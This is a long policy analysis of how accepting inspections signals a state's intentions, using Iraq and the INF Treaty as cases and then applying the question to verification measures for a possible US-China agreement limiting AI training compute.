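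These findings should have made even an official who distrusted Saddam completely less sure that Iraq had hidden weapons. If he was 90% sure beforehand and the inspectors had a 50% chance of finding any weapons that existed, their failure to find any should have lowered his confidence to 82%. If they had a 90% chance, it should have fallen to 47%. He could have remained fairly confident only by assuming that inspectors were bad at finding weapons, as many American officials did. These officials also suspected that Iraq was moving its weapons ahead of the visits, so every empty building looked to them like proof of concealment.

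Iraq could still have sent a credible signal by doing more than the threat required. American officials contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which had dismantled six nuclear bombs before anyone forced it to, then opened its records and sites to inspectors. Iraq let inspectors into its sites but was slow to offer documents and private interviews with its scientists. The comparison was a little unfair, because South Africa had bombs to account for, while Iraq was trying to prove that it had nothing left. Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 and kept poor records of the destruction.

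Saddam did hope to resume weapons work later, so Washington was right to distrust his intentions and wrong only about what weapons he had. Inspection under threat can establish quite well what weapons a state has, provided the state making the threat is willing to believe the findings.

### When the sender changes

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over a missile that did not exist when Gorbachev signed it. Gassert and colleagues report that the Obama administration began complaining publicly in 2014 that Russia was violating the treaty by developing a new medium-range missile. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw. His government gave formal notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

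Russia denied the charge throughout. It said the missile, the 9M729, could fly no more than 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's lower limit, and showed one to foreign journalists and military attachés in January 2019. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania, which it said could fire cruise missiles. NATO backed the American finding cautiously, and its secretary general called a Russian violation "the most plausible assessment". Inspectors could not settle the dispute because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, after the agreed thirteen years.

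The American finding is probably correct, but it doesn't show that Gorbachev was insincere in 1987. His signal was evidence about his own government, and by the time of the finding he had been out of power for more than twenty years and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

A violation also does not prove that the later Russian government was expansionist. The treaty bound only two countries, and Gassert and colleagues note that both felt constrained by it as China and North Korea developed missiles of the banned ranges. A security-seeking Russia might have wanted to match its neighbours, but it could have done so legally by withdrawing with six months' notice, as the United States eventually did. Building the missile in secret would have kept the United States bound while Russia was not, which is harder to explain by fear of China.

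Trust in a government should therefore fade with time, even if nothing bad happens. Suppose a series of concessions has raised trust to 0.87. If a security-seeking government has a 5% chance each year of being replaced by an expansionist one, and changes in the other direction are ignored, trust falls to 0.52 after ten years. Fresh signals can restore it, but the INF Treaty provided fewer of them as its inspections tapered off.

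The treaty's destruction of missiles had a longer-lasting effect than its inspections. Because both sides had destroyed their missiles, a Russian government with different aims still had to develop and test a new one, which gave the Americans years to notice. A right to inspect ends when it expires or a new government revokes it, but destroyed weapons take time to replace, so destroying them offers some protection even against a successor who never meant to keep the bargain.

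### What a receiver should ask

A government deciding how much to trust a state that has let inspectors in can put four questions to its own analysts.

- *Could the state have afforded to refuse?* If not, acceptance reveals little about its aims. Analysts should look instead at anything it offered beyond what its poverty or its rival's threats required.
- *What did the inspection block?* The answer should name something an expansionist would badly want and a security-seeking state would not miss.
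- *What could the state move out of sight?* Missile plants are hard to hide, but a germ laboratory can pass for a vaccine factory. Analysts also need to consider weapons that the agreement doesn't cover, and whether the state has resisted questions about them.
- *How long will the sender's aims last?* A policy that depends on one leader may end with him. It is safer to rely on it if his opponents have accepted it too, or if a successor would need years to rebuild what the agreement destroyed.

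## What accepting AI verification would expose and prevent

Most proposals for verifying an AI agreement concentrate on computing power because inspectors can find it and count it. Developing advanced AI takes data, algorithms and specialised chips. Data and algorithms take up almost no space and are easy to copy, but the chips fill whole buildings and use a great deal of electricity. In 2025, training one of the largest models took tens of thousands of them, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues. Few companies can make these chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them.

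A chip is harder to judge than a missile. The same hardware can train a banned model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. A satellite photograph of a data centre shows roughly how big it is but not what it is computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that monitoring from outside cannot reliably verify that states are following rules on AI development. An AI agreement would therefore depend far more than the INF Treaty did on what the host chose to show.

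The host might also have more to lose. Looking inside a missile canister at Votkinsk did not give the Americans a missile, but anyone who copies an AI model's *weights*, the numbers it acquires in training, has most of what makes up the model. A rival could also use stolen algorithms to get more out of its own chips. Governments may want to hide what their armed forces do with AI, and chip makers want to hide flaws in their products. Much of the technical work on AI verification is aimed at checking compliance without exposing any of this, which would reduce the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

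Suppose two states agree to limit the computation used to train any AI model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors would have to check both that each state's declarations are accurate and the declared work is within the rules, and that the state is doing no undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. Checking only some of this is of little use, because a state that wants to cheat will choose whichever route inspectors watch least.

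### Visits and location reports

The simplest measure is on-site inspection. Each state declares its data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors visit the sites, count the chips, check them for tampering and set up cameras to make sure none leave. They return for random checks or when something looks wrong.

Inspectors who visit a data centre learn how the building is laid out, what hardware it contains and how the machines connect. Harack and colleagues think it very unlikely that they would pick up highly sensitive information just by walking through. The main secret at risk is the data centre's location. Armed forces that depend on AI may not want a rival to know where all their chips are, much as Soviet leaders in the 1950s did not want to reveal their strategic sites. Baker and colleagues respond that the superpowers later told each other where their nuclear bases were.

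Visits make it hard to move declared chips to a secret site, but an inspector who has counted 20,000 chips cannot tell what they are computing. A state that planned to break the training limit inside a declared data centre could readily accept such visits. In the terms of the earlier illustration, the exposure cost and the share of cheating stopped are both low, so both types of state would accept.

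Visits would achieve much more if the agreement required states to switch the chips off. Inspectors could then confirm that the machines were idle without learning anything about the models stored on them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats complete shutdown as the dependable last resort at any site under inspection. As with missiles, a ban is easier to verify than a ceiling. But a shutdown would also deprive a peaceful state of all the legitimate work its chips would have done.

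Governments could start inspection visits almost at once. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated twenty measures for readiness, and physical inspection was the only one of the six verification measures in the top category, "currently deployable". Scher and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. MIRI believes that powerful AI built under present conditions would most likely kill everyone. But the world has millions of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues consider it infeasible to inspect all of them often. They propose that inspectors check each data centre thoroughly once and small samples after that.

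Inspectors could also check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area. The inspector learns roughly where the chip is without learning what it is computing. This would help stop a state from diverting chips to another country or a secret site, and the location can be kept too imprecise for military targeting.

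Ansari rates software versions of these reports as near-term and cites an estimate that they would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Versions that could resist determined tampering still need research. MIRI's *Summary*, a restatement from March 2026, warns that chip makers did not design their current security to withstand a well-resourced attacker, so a state might be able to falsify the reports.

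### Interviews and records

Inspectors can also ask people what they are working on and compare the answers with one another and with the state's declarations. A whistleblower programme gives employees a protected way to report violations. Interviews and whistleblowing could each uncover almost any kind of cheating, including a hidden data centre that no camera covers. They could also expose an equally wide range of secrets, because an engineer who knows about a forbidden project probably also knows the algorithms behind permitted ones. Baker and colleagues would therefore keep whistleblowers' reports out of public view and limit what the reports cover.

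Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little preparation, but assessments disagree about how well they work. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective. Harack and colleagues see severe limits when the stakes are high, because a government could choose whom the inspectors meet and staff its secret projects with loyal people.

The Soviet biological weapons programme supports both views. It took a defector to reveal its size, but he came forward well over a decade after Moscow had expanded it. An AI agreement would be of little use if it took that long for an insider to reveal a violation.

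Company records would reveal less. Firms that rent out computing power already log, for billing, which chips each customer uses, for how long, and how much power the chips draw. These logs would show an inspector who was doing large amounts of computing without revealing the models. According to Ansari, software has used such data to distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But the operators in those tests were cooperative, and nobody had systematically tried the method on one that was hiding something. The logs also omit computing that a government or company does on its own premises.

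### Recording what the chips do

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors need evidence of what the chips have computed, and the most direct source would be the chips themselves. Built-in security features could ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software would sign a certificate identifying the code and data that had produced a given model, and the inspector would read the certificate rather than the code.

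Baker and colleagues think that features built into a chip to certify its work would give the clearest view of that work but have the worst security problems. If the features were flawed, a host could falsify the certificates or a rival could gain access to a model's weights. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and Baker's team estimates that replacing four million chips, roughly the number produced in 2023, would cost $120 billion. To convince a rival that the features are sound, the manufacturer might also have to disclose its designs, along with any weaknesses in them. Ansari lists certificates of this standard among the measures that still need research.

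Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's input. Leading chips already offer it, so states could bring part of the world's chip stock under such a system fairly quickly. They leave open whether it is secure enough for rival governments to rely on.

With a separate device next to the AI chip, engineers would not have to redesign the chip itself. In one family of designs, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), a small processor in a tamper-resistant case compares the chip's activity with the work its owner has declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

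Some versions could also block forbidden work or shut the chip down. That would stop more cheating, but the host would give up control as well as information, and a peaceful government has good reason to fear a rival that can shut down its chips. The host could instead keep that control and let the inspector see each time it authorises the chips to run.

Simple power meters could also help. An inspector could estimate how much computing a data centre has done from its electricity use, then subtract the work the operator can account for. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 100 days, or one million chip-days. If the operator can account for 95% of them, the remaining 50,000 are enough to run only 500 chips for the whole period. That is too little for a forbidden project that needs 5,000 chips for 100 days. Baker and colleagues say the method has unsolved technical problems, including how to estimate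 the power a given job should need.

Inspectors could also monitor the cables that carry data into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway through which all this traffic would pass. The gateway computes short digital fingerprints, or *hashes*, of the data and sends only these to the inspector, while the operator keeps the data. Nobody can reconstruct the data from its fingerprint, but if the inspector later asks to check a particular piece, the operator can't substitute another, because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

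The gateway would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden training run out of the building unnoticed. That would remove much of the reason for the run, though the gateway would not prevent it. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They leave it to others to ensure that no traffic bypasses the gateway.

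A cruder network measure is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. Training a large model across many groups requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering users' questions does not. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to one another and very slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would have to examine the equipment but would never see any code, so this measure could stop a good deal of cheating while exposing little. It may not work for long. Ansari reports that companies have already trained models with up to ten billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, though these are far smaller than the leading models.

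### A data centre that both sides trust

Fingerprints show that an operator has not changed its records, but a person or machine has to examine the models and code to find out whether the recorded work was permitted. The usual proposal is to do this in a special data centre that both sides trust.

In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspecting state supplies and guards the computers, so it can trust their results. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the building, so its secrets stay inside. It sends in a sample of its models, data and code. The computers check the sample against the fingerprints, rerun part of the work to see whether it produces the declared result, and test whether the work broke any rule. The computers output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail".

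Inspectors can detect falsification by checking only a sample of records. If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, an inspector who checks 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

If the system works, the inspector learns almost nothing except whether the host state has complied, but a security failure could let a rival take the model weights and algorithms together. The inspecting state would also take a risk, because a host that saw the secret tests could prepare its models to pass them.

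Harack and colleagues describe a stricter arrangement in which each side locks a newly trained model with its own digital key. The developer can't use the model until the model has passed the tests and the inspecting state has released its key. A developer that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would want to resolve any doubts quickly, but it would also depend on a rival state not to invent new ones.

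In a small precedent, Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing to run private safety tests in a pilot project with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But a friendly institute and a willing company are much easier to satisfy than two hostile governments, and Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both rivals trust "a tall order".

| Measure | What the inspector learns | Main secrets at risk | What it would stop | Readiness |
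|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site visits | Number and layout of chips | Locations of military chips | Removal of declared chips | Usable now |
| Interviews and records | Projects, customers, amount of computing | Algorithms, military uses | Any violation an insider reports | Usable now, reliability disputed |
| Location reports | Rough position of each chip | Locations of military chips | Diversion to other places | Near-term, except against a determined state |
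| Attesting chips or devices | Whether work matches declarations | Weights, algorithms, chip flaws | Forbidden work on known chips | Years of research |
| Network monitoring | Fingerprints of traffic | Little, if the gateway is sound | Export of results from secret work | Design stage |
| Trusted data centre | Pass or fail | Weights, algorithms, the inspector's tests | False or forbidden declared work | Years of research |

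The measures a treaty would need most are the least mature, a pattern Ansari calls a structural mismatch. The measures available now mostly show where chips are and who owns them. Accepting only those would be weak evidence of a state's intentions, since it could still cheat in most of the possible ways.

### Chips that nobody has declared

Even perfect monitoring of declared data centres would not reveal hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that these focus mostly on declared sites and less on finding hidden chips. They consider declared sites the more manageable problem and expect enforcement to fail first at finding hidden chips.

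The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. It looked only for large facilities and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency would do better. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 leading chips of the early 2020s. Smaller ones look much like other buildings. As algorithms improve, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, so inspectors will have to find smaller and more numerous sites.

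New chips are easier to follow because few companies make them. Inspectors could track each one from the factory to a declared data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten think no covert factory could currently make leading chips. If the tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

Much of the burden of inspection would fall on manufacturers in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Their consent would make cheating harder but would reveal nothing about the intentions of the United States or China. A state with its own chip industry would have to open its own factories, and its agreement to do so could reveal more about its intentions to a rival.

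A state with undeclared chips could open all its declared data centres to inspectors and lose very little, just as the Soviet Union could admit missile inspectors while its biological weapons laboratories kept operating. Proving that a state has no undeclared chips is much harder than showing inspectors the declared ones. At best, a peaceful state can account for nearly all the chips it is known to have bought.

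### Why neither side trusts the other's hardware

Most of these measures fail if someone has secretly altered the equipment, and each side has reason to suspect the other. The inspected state may fear that a device supplied by the inspecting state will copy its secrets or disable its chips, while the inspecting state may fear that a device supplied by the inspected state will show compliance regardless of what the chips are doing.

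Examining an advanced chip is not enough to verify it. The chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying it. Taking one chip apart would not verify another, because nobody knows how to show that two chips are identical. The two sides could watch each other's factories make the chips, but that would reveal manufacturers' trade secrets, which their governments regard as a matter of national security.

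The suspicion has some basis. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. A finished chip gives outside experts far less to examine than a published standard, which they can study for years.

This makes the exposure cost of AI verification unusually uncertain. Suppose a monitoring device would expose nothing if it were sound, but the host would lose 40 if it contained a hidden way to steal data. If the host sees a 10% chance of that, its expected exposure cost is 4. If it sees a 30% chance, the expected cost is 12. In the earlier illustration, the agreement was worth 10 to either side, so a peaceful state would accept the device in the first case and refuse it in the second only because it distrusted the supplier.

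One remedy is to keep the devices simple. Equipment that measures power or records traffic does not need the most advanced chips, so engineers can build it with older manufacturing methods. The resulting chips are simple enough to examine, and both sides can take random samples apart. However, these devices are slower, which matters most where chips exchange enormous amounts of data. Sampling also works only if a cheat would have to alter many devices.

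Another remedy is for the rivals to share the design work. Aarne and Petrie suggest a joint project where engineers must justify every choice to the other side, which would make it harder to slip in a deliberate weakness. If the two sides can't work together that closely, each could supply one of a pair of processors that do the same calculation, and the device would lock whenever the results differed. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor. Both would still have to trust the case around the processors, so each side might supply a case, with one inside the other. Duplication might raise the cost of the security equipment from, say, 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

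The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose needs no processor that both sides trust. When it sends fingerprints to the inspector, a passive optical splitter gives the host an identical copy of the signal. The host can therefore confirm, without trusting the inspector's electronics, that nothing else is leaving.

Physical inspection has to cover the gaps in these designs. Inspectors can watch the equipment being installed, then seal it and put cameras around it. Ansari argues that the aim should be to make tampering evident, as international nuclear inspectors do, because no equipment is completely tamper-proof. The nine-day dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk was a simpler version of this problem. An AI agreement would involve many more machines, so the parties would do well to settle such questions before signing.

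### How soon it could work

According to both the Oxford and MIRI assessments, states could begin physical inspections without new technology, but new security features inside chips will probably take years. Both warn that verification will become harder as algorithms improve and training spreads across many sites, and that little is likely to happen without strong political will.

Researchers differ on how much governments could verify today. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified now but could be after about five years of serious effort. They think engineers might develop and install some devices outside the chips within months. Scher and Thiergart wrote that many agreements could probably be verified even if the need arose very soon, although the vast majority of the methods they studied still needed years of research.

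Scher and Thiergart disagree with Harack and colleagues less than it seems, and mainly about how much exposure states will tolerate. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments frightened enough to sign an agreement will let inspectors into their data centres, and that this access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues set a harder test, since they want detailed rules that even armed forces and intelligence agencies could accept without giving up their secrets. They expect only limited verification of AI in weapons, even after five years of work.

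Later work has narrowed the gap only slightly. The gateway design of June 2026 supports the Oxford team's optimism about devices outside the chip, but it still needs a trusted data centre to check the records, and nobody has shown that rival states could build one. Ansari cites an estimate that new security features for chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. A programme begun in spring 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. By then chip manufacturing may have spread to more companies and countries, making chips harder to track.

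Thorough verification today would be intrusive, with foreign inspectors entering a government's data centres and questioning its engineers. A peaceful government could reasonably wait for methods that expose less, so refusing now would be weak evidence of hostile plans. That excuse is less convincing if the government also refuses to help develop those methods.

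## What would make accepting AI verification credible

Researchers were asking how a state could signal good intentions about AI before engineers had built most of the tools for checking them. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied the theory of costly signals to AI in its study *Decoding Intentions*. CSET defines the term a little differently from Kydd. It calls a signal costly if the sender will pay a political, reputational or financial price for backing down or breaking its word. It distinguishes four kinds:

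- *Tying hands*: a government commits itself in public, for example by announcing a policy on military AI.
- *Sunk costs*: it pays at the outset, for example by building facilities to test AI models.
- *Installment costs*: it pays over time, for example by accounting for the chips in its data centres or accepting continuing verification.
- *Reducible costs*: it pays at the outset but can recover some of the cost later, for example by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

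These kinds differ mainly in when the sender bears the burden, but a rival needs to know which type of state bears more of it. A testing facility would cost a peaceful government and an expansionist one the same amount, so building one resembles paying the non-refundable fee in the landlord example. Continuing verification is more promising, because an expansionist government has to hide its forbidden work from inspectors for as long as they keep coming. But if it plans to break the agreement after a year, it expects to bear that burden for only a year, so good conduct in the first year is weak evidence of peaceful intent.

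Shortly before the 2024 American election, Brundage made the broader argument, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, that companies and armed forces will cut corners on safety if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. By "benign" he means that outsiders can be confident that the developer won't cause a catastrophe by accident or let someone else cause one, and that what it says about its risks and uses is complete and accurate. They can also be confident that it isn't planning deliberate harm, and that others would notice a change of plan in time to respond.

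Most of Brundage's test concerns competence and honesty, so a peaceful state with careless laboratories would fail it, while a careful expansionist state might pass most of it. Only the part about deliberate harm concerns a state's type, and that part requires warning of what a government will want later, which no inspection of present activity can fully provide.

Brundage worries most that proving an AI system harmless may do damage, because the information required can compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. For instance, an army that revealed which targets its autonomous weapons will refuse to attack would reassure its neighbours but also show an enemy how to disguise a tank. He suggests using neutral auditors who report a conclusion without passing on the evidence, and sharing information gradually as trust grows. He also thinks proof about individual projects won't reassure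 a rival until governments can rule out large secret ones.

The theory and the Soviet cases suggest five conditions under which accepting AI inspection would be good evidence of peaceful intent:

- The inspection blocks something that an expansionist state wants and a security-seeking state would not miss.
- The state can move little of the forbidden work to undeclared sites.
- A security-seeking state can survive the exposure.
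- The rival can see that the state has done what it promised.
- The state chose to accept, and nobody forced it to.

### What an expansionist would lose

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), by the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes an agreement that might meet the condition about blocking. In its example, the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. Each could still build powerful AI but could not surprise the other with it. This resembles the Stockholm rules on announcing military exercises. An expansionist state would miss the chance of surprise more than a peaceful one would.

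However, whether a state accepts may depend more on its place in the race than on whether its intentions are peaceful. Daley thinks mutual warning is attractive when neither side expects a small lead to last. If a large lead could become permanent, the leading state would weaken its own advantage by giving warning and would have no reason to join. The trailing state would welcome the agreement whatever its intentions. Acceptance is therefore better evidence of peaceful intent when it comes from the leader, and a leader's refusal is weak evidence of hostility.

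Fear can also make a peaceful state want what the agreement forbids. The earlier inspection example assumed that a security-seeking state gains nothing from cheating, but a government that expects the first state with a certain kind of AI to dominate the rest may want a secret project as insurance. If exposure harms it by 6 and inspection stops half the cheating, it refuses inspection once that insurance is worth more than 8 to it, so both types refuse. This problem was smaller with intermediate-range missiles, since a few hidden SS-20s could not have given either superpower control over the other.

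### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Undeclared sites are a greater problem for AI than for missiles because a hidden project needs less computing power each time algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous model takes 40,000 chips to train today, and better algorithms halve that number every year. A state declares 490,000 of its 500,000 chips, or 98%, and hides the other 10,000. The hidden chips are too few to train the model this year, but they will be enough in two years, even if the state acquires no more.

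An expansionist that expects this progress can sign now, knowing that the inspectors will soon be watching the wrong thing. Daley points out that the limit also becomes obsolete, because a permitted training run may eventually produce the kind of model the limit was meant to prevent. Developers can also make a finished model more capable without a new training run, by letting it reason for longer before it answers. The parties would have to keep lowering the limit and widening what they monitor. Each revision would give them another chance to see who resists, but a peaceful state might resist too, because a lower limit would cover more of its ordinary work.

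### Secrets in the same building

Even a peaceful state might have to refuse inspection because it would reveal too much. At Votkinsk, inspectors only had to tell a banned missile from a permitted one. With AI, a single cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Daley lists what an inspector might learn while checking the size of one training run: how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading company organises its most valuable process.

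AI makes such scraps of information more useful. An analyst who combines compliance reports with electricity use, satellite pictures and job advertisements might work out when a laboratory will finish its next model. The host also has to consider what a rival could learn from stored reports in a few years, when AI is better. So the host restricts what it provides, the rival becomes less certain of compliance, and the rival's domestic critics demand more access, which revives the host's fear of spying. Better monitoring can therefore leave less room for agreement, a worse version of the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described.

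Former American officials have given China some reason to be wary. In July 2026 several of them argued that AI safety talks served American interests because they offered insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This is a sensible way to defend the talks in Washington, but a Chinese official could see it as a reason to say as little as possible.

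In the United States, private companies own many of the secrets that inspection could expose, and CSET notes that firms' interests may conflict with those of the state where they are based. This makes both acceptance and refusal harder to interpret. If a government opens a company's data centre to inspectors, the loss may fall mostly on shareholders, so officials may be giving up less than it seems. A peaceful government may also refuse because its companies have lobbied against inspection, and a rival that sees only the refusal can't tell whose interests caused it.

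### Seeing it done in time

A state could give up a forbidden AI project and have little evidence that it had done so. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contrasts this with nuclear inspection, where the enrichment level shows whether uranium is suitable for a reactor or a bomb. Computation leaves no such physical trace. Nuclear inspectors can also decide how often to visit by calculating how long a state would need to make enough material for a weapon, but nobody can yet predict AI progress that well.

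The timing and frequency of inspections affect how much accepting them reveals about a state's intent. Suppose a forbidden training run lasts 90 days at a site where any visit would expose it. If inspectors come on fixed dates six months apart, the host can start the day after they leave and finish long before they return. If they come at random, twice a year on average, the run still has about a 61% chance of escaping notice. Twelve random visits a year would reduce that to about 5%. An expansionist state might readily accept the fixed visits or the two random ones. As Daley says, a rival that learns of a run only after the state has trained and copied the model has had no warning.

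Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance they will accept, and better monitoring technology can't make that decision for them. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. They failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year still allowed underground tests, the kind that required inspectors to verify. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents treating every imaginable evasion as proof that an agreement is worthless. A peaceful state could then admit inspectors and comply fully without convincing others of its intentions.

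### Opening a few data centres

Suppose a state that has declared 20 large data centres lets a rival inspect some of them before any wider agreement exists. In this invented example, the goodwill the state gains is worth 3 to it whether it is peaceful or expansionist, and it loses 0.25 in exposed secrets for each site it opens. An expansionist state also has a forbidden project, worth 12 to it, at one of the 20 sites. Inspectors who visit that site will recognise the project and end it.

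| Who picks the sites | Sites opened | Goodwill minus exposure | Expansionist's expected loss | Security-seeking state | Expansionist state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | 2 | 2.5 | 0 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Rival | 2 | 2.5 | 1.2 | Accepts | Accepts |
| Rival | 5 | 1.75 | 3 | Accepts | Refuses |
| Rival | 15 | −0.75 | 9 | Refuses | Refuses |

If the host picks the sites, both the peaceful state and the expansionist open two of them. The expansionist gets the same goodwill and keeps its project in one of the other 18 buildings, so the rival learns nothing about which type it faces. If the rival picks four to eleven sites, only the peaceful state accepts inspection. With fewer, the expansionist also accepts and risks being caught, and with more, the peaceful state gains nothing by accepting.

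Accepting inspection separates peaceful states from expansionist ones only if inspectors can reliably recognise what they find. If they recognise the project only half the time, the expansionist's expected loss from opening five sites falls to 1.5, and it accepts inspection. If it can move the project to an undeclared building, it loses nothing, no matter who picks the sites. Inspectors on a site visit can't yet recognise such a project, so a state that opened a few sites now would give very weak evidence of its intentions.

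The rival could learn more by asking for a second visit to sites of its own choosing. A refusal would not be conclusive, since the host may have more legitimate secrets than the rival supposes, but an acceptance would be better evidence than the original offer. Opening a few sites would also give both sides practice. Brundage recommends pilot projects like the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could measure underground nuclear explosions. He thinks such projects should begin in industry, though armed forces might eventually test one another's AI systems directly.

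### How privacy can weaken the signal

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering firm Amodo, gives examples of claims a developer could prove while keeping its model weights and training data secret. The developer might show that certain chips are used only to run finished models, not to train new ones, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo builds tools for this kind of verification, so its optimism is unsurprising, but many others share its aim.

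The difficulty is that expansionists also find a private inspection easier to accept. In the earlier example, where the agreement was worth 10, the cheating gain was 12 and inspection stopped half the cheating, a peaceful state accepts if its exposure cost is below 10 and an expansionist accepts if it is below 4. Suppose a rival doesn't know the host's exposure cost and thinks every value from 0 to 20 is equally likely for either type. Its trust starts at 0.2. Better privacy technology then reduces the range of possible costs:

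| Possible exposure cost | Security-seeking states that accept | Expansionist states that accept | Trust after acceptance | Trust after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 50% | 20% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| 0 to 10 | 100% | 40% | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0 to 5 | 100% | 80% | 0.24 | 0 |
| 0 to 2.5 | 100% | 100% | 0.20 | Nobody refuses |

Halving the exposure here doubles the number of states of each type that accept, so acceptance is as informative as before. Every peaceful state now accepts, so a refusal identifies a state as expansionist. Further reductions add only expansionists, which makes acceptance less informative. In the last row, the safeguards work perfectly and acceptance provides no information about intent.

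This is no reason to expose secrets unnecessarily. An agreement that everyone accepts and that stops half the cheating may do more for security than an offer of more revealing inspections that produces no agreement. But governments that also want acceptance to signal peaceful intent will need better detection along with better privacy. In this example, an inspection that stopped more than five-sixths of the cheating would keep every expansionist from accepting, even if it exposed no secrets. The on-chip devices that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse favour could in principle provide both detection and privacy, though only on chips that carry them.

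The technology is not yet good enough for this to be a pressing problem. Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that they could do the same for a whole monitoring system facing a hostile state. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse write that zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact about a model without revealing anything else about it, still take too much computing power for most AI uses.

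### What Washington and Beijing have offered

By early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments were discussing AI regularly, but neither had publicly offered to let the other inspect its data centres. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). Days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for such alerts and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

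The two governments announced this in almost the same words. The main difference was that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and China's State Council wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026, quotes both). The White House did not explain what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a speech, Bessent also said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

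A government gives up almost nothing by setting up a channel for reporting AI failures, whether it is peaceful or expansionist. Using the channel could reveal more about its intent, because reporting a serious failure of its own model exposes a weakness that its rival might not have noticed. But an expansionist government could report small failures and hide important ones, so the rival would need another way to learn what had happened.

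After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no means of checking this. An outsider could hardly tell whether an officer had made a decision or had approved what a program recommended. Both governments may mean the promise, but without verification, a government that didn't mean it could make it just as easily.

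At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). China's foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism in its account of the meeting. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had already said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up. Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that he didn't know whether America would pause if the risks became intolerable, since China might not.

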